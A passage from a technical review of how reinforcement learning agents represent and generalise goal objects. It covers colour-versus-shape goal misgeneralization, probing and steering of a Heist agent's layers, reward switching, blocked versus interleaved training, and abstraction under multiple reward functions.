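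This seems to conflict with the coin detector that researchers found in 2020. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background briefly raised that network's value estimate from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network detected it as a coin. But the shape was next to a wall, so perhaps the network's coin feature depended partly on a coin's usual surroundings. The two groups also used different versions of the game, and their networks may have learned different features.

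*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this kind of failure by also scoring agents on the substitute goal, which the researchers never used for training. Trends in these scores mirrored trends in the scores on the true goal, which suggests that the agents had kept their skills and were pursuing the substitute.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar ambiguity between colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This looks like evidence that the agent had learned colour instead of shape.

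Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested that interpretation by training more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that shrinking the game's images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time, so they redesigned the objects and used small mazes without dead ends. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the training levels.

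Most of these agents again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line. The network receives each colour as red, green and blue values, and yellow is high in both red and green. On a black background, an agent that detects the training object by its red values can't detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. For an agent that uses the green values, a green line looks exactly like the line it was trained on. The apparent choice between colour and shape was therefore partly a choice between two colour values, either of which was enough to earn the reward.

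If this explanation were complete, an agent's choice between a green and a red line should predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The first choice explained 56% of the variation in the second, so something else also mattered, possibly shape. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. The researchers did not examine the agents' hidden layers, but their results show that agents with the same network design and the same reward can learn to rely on different features.

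In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes with a single goal object, such as a red cross, and then tested them with every pair of 24 coloured shapes. Shape usually influenced what the agents pursued more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest. Training on one feature could also raise or lower the value of an untrained feature, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion.

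In their model of these preferences, φ lists the features of the training object and φ′ those of another object, and a matrix S describes how readily the agent learns to value each feature. If the model's values start at zero and training is complete, the value V of the other object relative to the training object is

V(φ′) / V(φ) = (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Suppose S only multiplies each feature by its salience, which is 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red". Training on a red cross gives ‖Sᵀφ‖² = 2² + 1² = 5. A black cross then has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5, even though neither has given a reward. Squaring turns a twofold difference in salience into a fourfold difference in value. Feature confusion adds entries to S that link different features, and the model fitted the agents' choices better with these entries.

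This model describes behaviour, and its variables need not correspond to directions in a hidden layer. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history. That is a serious limitation given the effect of the random seed in the colour experiments, although they argue that the many combinations of colour and shape partly make up for it.

If the red ball were the only object in the grid, an agent could earn the same reward of 1 by detecting "red", "ball" or simply "not floor". Rule A avoids this ambiguity because the red box and the blue ball each share one feature with the red ball, and the agent loses the reward if it touches either.

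An agent can also come to value objects that give no reward themselves. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

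### Three keys and a gem

That game is an adaptation of Procgen's Heist, in which up to three locked doors stand between the agent and a gem. The agent has to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, before it can reach the gem. In the standard game only the gem gives a reward, of 10, so the keys have value only because they lead to it. A master's student trained a PPO agent on Heist to an average reward of 9.99 per episode and examined how its network represented the keys and the gem.

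The student placed the agent in a T-shaped maze and recorded its activations as it walked towards an object. At each step, the student swapped in each of the four objects and left the rest of the image unchanged. The same channels were active for all four, but at different average levels. During the walk, these averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation between objects of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a. The student concluded that the network mainly distinguishes the objects by how strongly they activate shared channels.

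These correlations are partly a result of the method. The agent takes the same path in all four recordings, so activity that depends on its position will rise and fall the same way in each, whatever the object is. Correlation also ignores constant differences, so the averages (1, 2, 4) and (3, 4, 6) have a correlation of exactly 1. Recording the same walk with no object in the maze would have shown how much of the agreement came from the path.

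Shared channels are also not enough to establish a magnitude code, because two keys could activate the same channels in different proportions. Testing for one would require subtracting the empty-maze activity from the activity for each key and comparing the directions of the differences. A linear network with one value output would produce such a code, but this network has nonlinear units and must also choose actions.

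The student also found that strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze the agent had yet to visit. The average activation in one conv4a channel rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end as the agent collected the objects. When the student set the activations to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the fourth in every trial. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep it out of an arm, whichever object was there. These channels seem to represent something coarser than a particular key, roughly whether the agent still has something to do in that part of the maze. Differences in their average activity may therefore reflect how much of the level remains as well as which object is present.

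Changing the average activation level also changed the agent's target. With no locks in the four-armed maze, the agent normally went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in conv4a made it choose the green key in 94%, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. But in an earlier layer, conv2a, the agent chose the red key most often, in 75% of trials, when 0.3 was added. Whether higher or lower activation favours the red key therefore depends on the layer.

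Linear probes measured where in the network one could read the current target and the direction in which to move:

| Probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

In the student's interpretation, the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then turn it into a movement. The results for the middle layers support this, but those for the first and last layers are puzzling. In conv1a, the probe on the whole layer performed at chance in identifying the target, although several individual channels detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. A linear probe could have matched any of these channels by ignoring the others, so its low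 accuracy probably reflects how it was trained. The result for fc3 is also at chance, even though the student says the network forms its action probabilities in this layer, and those should carry at least some information about direction.

Even the 99.3% in conv3a is consistent with more than one kind of code. A linear classifier can separate four objects whether each has its own direction or they correspond to four levels of activity along a single direction. The probe may also have detected which objects were visible instead of which one the agent was pursuing, because the order is fixed and the blue key is always the next target if it is still in the maze.

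The student also trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at once. It can sometimes separate concepts that the original units mix together, but here it found no separate feature for each object. Much like the original channels, a single feature could steer the agent towards several objects, depending on how strongly the student activated it.

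However, most of the successful edits in this test needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they may have activated pathways the network does not normally use, a risk Grant and colleagues describe. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations almost perfectly with only four times as many features as channels. If the pressure to keep features inactive was weak, the autoencoders could have copied the layer's existing organisation without separating anything.

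Sparse autoencoders have found more distinct features in another agent. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a transformer that played the Game of Hidden Rules, where the player must work out which bucket each shape belongs in. The agent learned two rules that assigned shapes to buckets differently, without ever receiving a label for the current rule. The autoencoder's features recovered the structure of the rules, and some also corresponded to strategies, such as testing one rule and switching after negative feedback. However, this agent differs from the Heist agent in both its network and its task.

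### Comparing the cheese and Heist agents

The student suggests that an agent with one goal may represent it differently from an agent with several, since the cheese agent has channels dedicated to the cheese, while the Heist agent reuses its channels for all four objects. This is plausible because walking to a blue key takes the same skills as walking to a red one. A network that learned one set of features for "the place to go" would not have to learn navigation separately for each object.

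The cheese agent cannot show that rewarding a single object produces channels specific to that object, because it had no other object to represent. Both sets of results are consistent with several channels marking places worth visiting and the agent moving towards them. If Mini and colleagues had put a key in their maze, the cheese channels might have responded to that too.

The agents also differ in much more than the number of goals. The cheese agent has 15 convolutional layers and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with the cheese always near one corner. The Heist agent has five convolutional layers and trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. A smaller network has fewer channels for each object, so objects might share channels more under any reward. The order of the objects in Heist is also fixed, so the effect of having several goals is mixed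 with the effect of having to remember or infer a sequence.

Each set of findings comes mainly from a single trained network, and most of the Heist results come from one checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The student found the negative activations at other checkpoints too, but the roles of individual channels changed between checkpoints. A difference between two networks is weak evidence about the effect of reward, given how much the random seed affected the agents trained on the yellow line.

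A better test would use one network design and one maze in which all four objects are always present. Researchers could train several agents on each of rules A, B and C, record the hidden-layer activations when each agent faces each object, and compare the vectors. Neither study varied the reward in this way.

### Foods of different value and targets of different colour

Other agents have faced several rewarded objects at once. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained PPO agents to forage in a simulated field with ten kinds of food. Five kinds raised the agent's satiety by 10 to 50 points and five lowered it by 5 to 25. The agent's reward at each moment was its current satiety, and it died if satiety reached zero. Sokoloski and colleagues kept the satiety values of the foods fixed and changed only what the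 foods looked like.

In one version, every nourishing food was a red apple and every harmful food was a blue apple. The agents collected red apples and avoided blue ones, but they could not pick out the most nourishing because all red apples looked the same. When most kinds of food had their own striped pattern, the agents tended to show the strongest preference for the most nourishing food and the strongest avoidance of the most harmful. When the foods were shown as photographs, agents without a memory had great difficulty telling them apart, while agents with a memory did better. A difference in reward can shape an agent's features only if the network can detect a corresponding difference in its input.

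Sokoloski and colleagues measured which foods the agents collected and examined the agents' value estimates, but they did not measure how similar the hidden representations were. For agents without memory that received their current satiety as an input, satiety and the time until the next meal together explained about three quarters of the variation in value estimates. If the hidden layer varies in a similar way, a similarity analysis of whole game states might mostly reflect these two variables and miss differences between foods that the agent uses.

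Features for different goals may also separate gradually. In a task with two rewarded locations, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that the representations were all similar at first and diverged as the agent explored. Similarly, the linear network learned what two balls had in common before it learned how they differed. But different moves lead to the two rewarded locations, so reward may not have caused the separation.

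Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) looked at a network that has to pursue different colours at different times. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, they analysed value networks trained with a variant of DQN, one in a small grid world and one in an underwater simulator. An extra input tells the network which colour of object to find. For each colour, Liu and colleagues searched for a smaller set of weights that would reproduce the network's value estimates, and then compared the sets:

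| | Grid world | Underwater simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that no colour needed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Remaining weights used for every colour | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Remaining weights specific to one colour | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Colour-specific weights attached to the extra input | 81.25% | 85.46% |

The network evidently reuses most of its weights across targets and uses the extra input to change its target. The underwater result is less informative because that network had not learned its tasks well and performed about equally on all of them. A network that barely distinguishes its targets would also share most of its weights across them.

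Even in the grid world, shared weights do not imply a shared code for the objects. A network that has to find red objects and pass by blue ones may need to detect both colours, and may need the same two detectors when the target changes to blue. Nearly all the weights would then count as shared, even if red and blue objects activated entirely different hidden units. Testing whether the objects share a code would require recording the hidden activations for a red and a blue object, with the extra input set to each target colour in turn.

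## When the reward switches from one object to another

Under rule D, the red ball gives a reward of 1 in odd phases and the blue ball gives the same reward in even phases. The boxes never give a reward. Both balls have value, as under rule B, but never at the same time. Whether an agent can treat the balls alike depends on what it can tell about the current phase.

### The values of the two balls under rule D

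Suppose the agent has no phase signal and odd and even phases are equally long. Touching either ball gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The agent can do no better than go to the nearer ball, so the partition is the same as under rule B, and the network can merge the balls. In the linear network with one value output, the balls' vectors would point the same way and each have length 0.59, compared with 0.84 under rule B. If odd phases lasted three times as long as even ones, the average rewards would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the network would have a magnitude code with vector lengths in a ratio of 3:1.

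A network learns these averages only if its training mixes the phases. Take a single value estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, and suppose the agent touches the red ball n times in every phase. The estimate eventually swings between q/(1 + q) at the end of an even phase and 1/(1 + q) at the end of an odd one, where q = 0.9ⁿ:

| Contacts with the red ball per phase | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
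|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The estimate stays near the average with one contact per phase, but with 50 the agent in effect relearns rule A in every phase, each time with a different ball. The balls then have different values at almost any moment, even though the agent has no phase signal.

With a phase signal, each object has a pair of values, one for odd phases and one for even phases. The pair is (1, 0) for the red ball, (0, 1) for the blue ball and (0, 0) for both boxes, so the objects form three groups. If the network had a separate output for each phase, the linear theory predicts that the representations of the two balls would be at right angles.

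More often, the phase is part of the input, which allows a coarser grouping of states. The red ball in an odd phase and the blue ball in an even phase both give a reward of 1, and every other combination of object and phase gives 0. Swapping the two balls and changing the phase together therefore leaves every reward unchanged. If phases change only between episodes, the states before and after this swap are bisimilar, and the coarsest sufficient feature is "the currently rewarded object". On the 5 × 5 grid, including the phase doubles the number of states to 12,751,200. Merging by this feature leaves 1,062,600, the same number as under rule A.

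A network cannot compute the feature by adding up evidence from colour and phase, because neither on its own predicts a ball's value. This is the "exclusive or" arrangement that Alleman and colleagues found a single hidden layer could not organise by label. Two layers are enough. Let each word below stand for an input that is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise:

u₁ = max(0, red + ball + odd − 2)

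u₂ = max(0, blue + ball + even − 2)

A unit in the next layer adds u₁ and u₂:

| Object and phase | First layer (u₁, u₂) | Second layer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball, odd | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Red ball, even | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ball, odd | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ball, even | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Either box, any phase | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first layer has a separate feature for each ball, and the second has one feature for whichever ball is currently rewarded. A trained network could learn this arrangement, much as the Heist agent's current target was easiest to read from its middle layers. But it doesn't have to, because an output connected directly to u₁ and u₂ would already predict every value correctly, so there would be no error for training to reduce by combining them into one feature.

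Averaging over phases would hide this structure. In the second layer, each ball has an average activation of 0.5, so the balls appear to have identical codes, although the layer distinguishes them in every phase. Comparing four vectors, one for each ball in odd phases and one for each in even phases, avoids this problem. If a layer follows colour, the red ball's two vectors will be similar, whereas if it follows payoff, the red ball's vector in odd phases will resemble the blue ball's in even phases.

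### Cues, memory and successive training stages

If a coloured border signals the phase, the network receives this cue along with the objects and can combine them as above. Its early layers should then have separate features for the balls, and later layers may have a merged one.

Without a cue, the agent can infer the phase from its last contact with a ball. A reward of 1 for touching red means the phase was odd, and a reward of 0 means it was even. To do this, the agent needs a recurrent network, which passes some of its activations on to the next time step. Contact ends the episode, so the network must keep this memory across the reset. It must also receive the reward as an input, because contact with a ball looks the same whether or not it is rewarded, and ordinary agents use the reward only to compute weight changes.

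An agent that distinguishes the two balls and remembers which one gave the reward last, but cannot foresee a switch, loses one episode per phase. In phases of 50 episodes, it can earn the reward in 98% of them, compared with 50% for an agent without memory. If the phase instead changes with probability h after every episode, touching the ball that gave the last reward has value 1 − h, and touching the other has value h. At h = 0.1, the values are 0.9 and 0.1. At h = 0.5, both values are 0.5, so memory is useless and the agent can go back to representing the two balls as the same without losing reward.

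In successive training stages, the agent learns one rule and then trains on the other, so only its weights carry information from the first stage to the second. In the linear network, suppose the first stage ends with output weights of (1, 0), the red ball's vector at (1, 0) and the blue ball's near (0, 0). When the reward switches to the blue ball, its vector grows in the same direction as the output weights and the red ball's vector, while the red ball's vector shrinks. At a learning rate of 0.1, the blue ball's predicted value reaches 0.96 after about 30 updates. The red ball needed about 60 in the first stage, starting from weights of 0.01. Someone who examined the network only at the end of each stage would find a single feature for "the rewarded ball", although the network never had any information about phases.

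This result changes if the red ball is missing from the second stage, because then no error corrects its predicted value. The blue ball's vector grows to a length of 0.79 and the output weight to 1.27, which makes the blue ball's predicted value 1. The red ball's vector is still (1, 0), so its predicted value rises to 1.27, and the network rates the old goal above the new one.

No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent under fixed and alternating object rewards and compared its hidden activations. The closest evidence on activations comes from networks that learned two cued tasks from correct answers instead of from rewards for their actions.

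### Blocked and interleaved training

In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022) based their networks on an experiment in which people decided whether to plant trees in two gardens. A tree's reward depended on its leafiness in the north garden and on its number of branches in the south garden. They gave the networks a version of the blob task with two extra inputs, which signalled whether the horizontal or the vertical position mattered.

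The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units and small initial weights. With interleaved training, which mixes the two tasks from trial to trial, it soon answered every trial correctly. Its hidden layer represented the relevant positions in the two tasks along separate lines at right angles to each other. One fifth of the hidden units responded to the relevant position in only one task.

With blocked training, the network trained on one task for a long period and then on the other. It learned the second task but forgot the first, answering first-task trials as if they belonged to the second. The hidden layer represented both tasks in the same way, and no task-selective units developed. The cue was always in the input, but it never changed within a block, so the network could learn each task without using it.

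For rule D, this suggests that a visible cue is not enough. If each phase lasts for thousands of episodes, the coloured border stays constant while the agent learns, so cued phases should work much like successive training stages. If the border changes every few episodes, the agent has to use it to keep predicting rewards correctly.

Interleaving helped by changing the weights from the cues. These weights started out random and became anticorrelated, so a hidden unit that received a positive input from one cue received a negative input from the other. Each cue therefore switched off ReLU units that the other task used. Flesch and colleagues report in their review that when researchers set these weights to be anticorrelated by hand, networks learned both tasks even in successive blocks. The ordinary network evidently had the capacity for both tasks and failed because blocked practice didn't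 teach it to use the cue.

The review also describes a comparison of recurrent networks trained on different cognitive tasks. The networks developed task-specific representations when the same input required different responses in different contexts, but their representations remained unstructured when it did not. The red ball under rule D requires different responses, since the agent should approach it in one phase and pass it by in the next.

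People show the opposite effect of practice schedule. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports that on interleaved test trials of the tree task, people were right 91.8% of the time after blocked training and 87.6% after interleaved training. The standard errors were 4.0 and 4.8 points, so these figures alone do not establish a difference. But Flesch's group analyzed the original experiment in detail and found that blocked training helped people apply the two rules independently of each other.

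To reproduce the human pattern, Flesch, Nagy and colleagues made two changes to the network. After each ordinary update, they added a Hebbian step that strengthened the connections between cues and hidden units that were active together, which let the network tie each cue to its own units even during a block. They also made the cue inputs "sluggish", so they carried over part of their value from earlier trials. This makes no difference in a block, where earlier trials had the same cue, but it blurs the two tasks together when they are interleaved. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* also describes a test on a deeper network with the original tree images, where training was unstable until the researchers restricted the Hebbian step to the weights from the cues.

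An agent would also get less feedback than these networks, which received the correct answer on every trial. It learns the reward only for the ball it touches. After a switch, an agent that always goes to the red ball finds out that red no longer brings a reward, but it must try the blue ball to learn that blue now does.

### Remembering which rule applies

Reward can teach a network to store a phase signal that it sees only briefly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (2019), an agent explored a 3D environment where an indicator object showed which of two objectives to pursue. The agent received only a weak reward signal and no instruction to store anything. In one episode, the recurrent network's hidden state changed sharply at step 21, when the indicator first came into view. A t-SNE map of 2,000 hidden states from 100 episodes showed three separate groups. These might correspond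 to the time before the agent had seen the indicator and to the two objectives, but the map alone does not establish this.

When an agent can't observe the current state directly, it has to compute it from its history. Allchin (2026) studied this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* using finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the number is even when the episode ends. The agent chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment chooses at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol but never the state.

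Allchin trained recurrent networks with 128 hidden units on these tasks and used linear probes to test whether their activations contained the current state. Networks of the same design predicted the state perfectly when they trained on the correct states, so any failure under reward was a failure of learning. The table compares PPO with A2C, an older and weaker policy-gradient method, on parity and on a task that depends on the remainder after division by three. Reward is a share of the best achievable, and probe gain is accuracy above that of always guessing the most common state:

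| | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gain | Remainder: reward | Remainder: probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

So with the same reward, one agent learned the hidden state and the other learned almost nothing about it. With five times as much training, A2C also learned the remainder task, and its probe gain rose to 0.34, but on parity it still did no better than random play.

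To find out which tasks cause trouble, Allchin trained PPO on 153 randomly generated automata. In 103 of them, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. The current state of such a "permutation automaton" always depends on the whole history, because no input erases the effect of earlier ones. The probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over guessing at predicting the state in 86 of these 103 automata and in 20 of the other 50. Only two of these 106 agents earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward, so doing well without learning the state was possible but rare.

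Allchin suggests an explanation in terms of credit assignment. In parity, a single random symbol later in the episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about the agent's earlier choice. With ten steps left after a choice, the reward is informative only if the agent controls all ten, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The calculation assumes the agent doesn't yet react to later symbols, so it describes an obstacle early in learning but doesn't prove that learning is impossible.

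Without a cue, the phase in rule D is also a hidden state. It should be easier to learn than parity, since one contact with a ball reveals the phase and makes all earlier contacts irrelevant. Allchin found that revealing the state even occasionally helps. In a task based on remainders after division by five, PPO's probe gain rose from 0.14 to 0.38 when an extra symbol revealed the current state on one step in ten and was random noise otherwise. The reward rose to 0.90. A version of rule D in which a bell marked each switch and the agent learned its total reward only after many phases would be closer to parity. These comparisons are analogies, because Allchin's automata had fixed reward rules.

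A network may also store the phase without using it well. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the probe gain was 0.62 but the agent earned only 41% of the achievable reward. In a similar task, Allchin edited the activations along the direction the probe had found for the state. Depending on the random seed, the agent's choice changed as predicted in 4 to 47% of cases, compared with 4 to 7% for edits in random directions.

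### What remains of an old goal

Brown and Young collected the most extensive data on successive stages of training, using agents in a maze. They first trained 12 agents, each on a different goal object, covering every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, making 96 more agents and 108 in all. They left out blue as a second goal because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results for blue would largely have repeated those for red. Each stage lasted three million moves, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other move.

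The tests covered 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours or shapes that were new to the agents. For each pair, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first. They summarised each agent's choices by giving every object an Elo score, the kind of score used to rate chess players. The difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent picks one over the other.

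Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over about 298 agents, including others that had trained with a worthless distractor in the maze. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though the 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects in training.

Agents kept the values they learned in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it also valued crosses. Agents trained on more distinct features pursued more kinds of objects.

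When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than usual. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages also made a difference when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they did not.

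Their model of these results, latent policy gradients, simulates training on ten numbers w, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object with features φ has the value v = φ · Sw, where S is the same matrix of feature saliences as before. The probability of reaching a goal that is alone in the maze is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). In each stage, the simulation changes w step by step to raise this probability, plus a bonus for randomness with weight τ. Every step moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, and the changes stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A complete stage therefore has the effect

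w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The term in round brackets is how far the goal's current value falls short of 1/τ. If the first stage has already given the new goal some value, the agent has less left to learn.

For example, let 1/τ be 1 and suppose S multiplies "cross" by 2 and "red" and "ring" by 1. Training on a red ring gives red and ring a value of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red. The second stage divides the missing 0.5 between cross and red in the ratio 4:1, since the salience enters squared:

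| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The second row shows all the effects that Brown and Young observed. Ring keeps its value. Compared with training on the red cross alone, red ends up three times as valuable and cross half as valuable. Reversing the stages doubles the value of cross. If the first goal were a blue ring, the red cross would start at 0, and the final values would be the same in either order.

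The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases when fitted to all 298 agents. A version that used only the last stage reached 77.3%, so the first stage clearly matters. But a version that treated both stages as simultaneous reached 87.1%, and Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for only a small part of the variation in preferences. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives did.

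All of this evidence is behavioural, and we cannot tell from preference scores whether the network represents the old and new goals separately. A lasting preference for diamonds could mean that the network still has a separate feature for diamonds. It could also mean that both goals activate the same feature, as in the linear network, where the red ball's value rose because the blue ball used the same direction.

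The result also can't be applied directly to rule D. In the two-stage training of the 108 agents, the old goal was absent from the second stage, so the agent couldn't learn that it no longer brought a reward. Under rule D, the red ball stays in the grid during even phases, and touching it ends the episode without a reward. This should erase much of its old value. Brown and Young also changed the goal only once, so their agents gained nothing by remembering the first one.

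### Switching back and forth

When the reward switches repeatedly, an agent benefits from remembering the old rule. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, moved a reward between two opposite corners of a 10 × 10 grid every 10,000 episodes. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which stored its values in a table, recovered slowly after every switch because its learned values led it away from the new location. This agent had no hidden features, so slow relearning after a switch does not by itself show that an agent's representation is poor.

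The agents that recovered faster stored each value as a chain of three linked numbers. Only the first number determined behaviour and changed directly with the reward. The others followed it at increasingly slow rates and pulled it back towards its earlier values. Kaplanis and colleagues compare this to liquid flowing between increasingly large beakers through increasingly narrow tubes. These agents were also slow to recover after the first switch, but they recovered much sooner after later ones because the slower numbers still reflected the reward's previous location.

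Kaplanis and colleagues then applied the method to the weights of a DQN that alternated between Cartpole and the game Catcher, and it reduced forgetting there too. The two tasks shared most weights, but each had its own adjustments to the strength and threshold of every hidden unit. These adjustments worked as a phase signal because the network always used the current task's set.

Agents may adapt more easily when only the reward changes than when the meaning of their input does. In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested several learning methods on sudden changes in small games. A2C's final score was close to the maximum when the sign of the reward reversed, but 0.33 out of 1 when the observations reversed instead. This may be because features that locate an object stay useful after its reward changes but become unreliable when the observations reverse. Luo measured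 scores and did not examine the agents' representations of objects.

Luo also found that stored experience can determine how fast an agent adapts. After the effects of the actions were reversed in the game Catch, DQN at first seemed to recover much more slowly than Disco103, an update rule that other researchers had discovered by automated search. Disco103 led by an average of 0.516 over the period after the reversal, but DQN had still been learning from moves it made before the reversal. DQN led by 0.090 when the replay buffers were the same size, and by 0.315 when Luo emptied the buffer at the reversal.

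Under rule D, the buffer's size would therefore affect what the network learns about the balls. A buffer of 50,000 moves, as Halvagal and colleagues used, holds ten phases of 5,000 moves. Without a phase signal, a DQN agent would learn from this mixture that each ball is worth about 0.5, provided it touched both equally often in every phase. If a coloured border in the images marked the phase, the same mixture would be interleaved training and could teach the network to use the border. If each phase lasted 500,000 moves, the buffer would contain only the current phase nine tenths of the time, and the agent would learn the two rules one after the other.

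## Training on many reward functions, and reusing features after the reward changes

Under rule D, the agent has to perform well under two reward functions. Other agents have to perform well under many, with an input that indicates the current one, or under a new reward function introduced after training. The whole set of reward functions determines which objects such an agent can treat alike.

### The common refinement

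Suppose an agent trains with the same four objects under two rules, and an extra input tells it which rule applies. Under the first rule, only the red ball gives reward, so the agent can treat the other three objects alike. Under the second, only blue objects give reward, so it can treat the two blue objects alike and the two red ones alike. A grouping that works under both rules can put two objects together only if the agent can treat them alike under each rule, which leaves three groups: the red ball, the red box and the two blue objects. This grouping is the common refinement of the two partitions, the coarsest grouping that separates every pair of objects that either partition separates.

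A table of payments shows the groups directly, because two objects belong together if their rows are the same:

| Object | "The red ball pays" | "Blue objects pay" | "Boxes pay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red box | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue box | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The blue ball and the blue box have the same values in the first two columns but different values in the third, so an agent that handles all three rules has to tell all four objects apart. On the 5 × 5 grid, if we merge states only by treating objects with the same values as interchangeable, the number of states rises from 1,062,600 under the first rule to 3,187,800 under the first two and 6,375,600 under all three.

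If each of k rules gives an object a reward of 0 or 1, each object's row has k binary entries, so the rules can separate objects into at most 2ᵏ groups. Two rules can separate four objects if each rule splits the groups made by the other, as "red objects are rewarded" and "balls are rewarded" do. If a coin flip determines whether each rule rewards each object, two given objects have the same row with probability 1/2ᵏ. Four objects form six pairs, so after ten such rules the expected number of pairs with identical rows is 6/1,024, or about 0.006. A few varied reward functions can therefore make almost every difference between objects relevant, but no number of rules that ignore colour can separate objects that differ only in colour.

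Without the task signal, as without the phase signal under rule D, an agent can learn only the average reward for each object. If the three rules in the table are equally common, that average is 1/3 for the red ball, the blue ball and the red box and 2/3 for the blue box, so the agent needs only two groups of objects. With the signal, only the layers that process the objects before the signal arrives need the common refinement, since later layers can again use a single feature for "rewarded now".

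### Which distinctions different rewards favour

A layer with limited capacity may have no room for the common refinement. Decision theory has a simple model of what happens then. An encoder φ sees an object x and passes on one of m signals. The agent sees only the signal and chooses an action, and its reward U depends on the object and the action. The worth of the encoder is what the best policy π can earn with it:

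U(φ) = max over π of E[ U(x, π(φ(x))) ]

If there are at least as many signals as objects, or as many as actions, the limit doesn't reduce the achievable reward, because the signal can identify the object or the action to take. With fewer signals, the encoder usually has to drop something useful, and the best information to drop may depend on the reward function.

If the agent could reproduce the signals of encoder φ′ by merging or scrambling those of φ, then φ is at least as good as φ′ under every reward function. The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse in the 1950s, showing that if the agent can't reproduce them this way, φ′ is better under some reward function. For example, neither colour nor shape can be worked out from the other, so whether an encoder of colour or an encoder of shape is better depends on which property the agent is rewarded for naming. Any way of dividing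 the objects into m groups is the best one for some reward function, namely a reward for naming the correct group. So no two-group abstraction of the four objects is best for every reward function, and a single abstraction can be best only across a narrower family of them.

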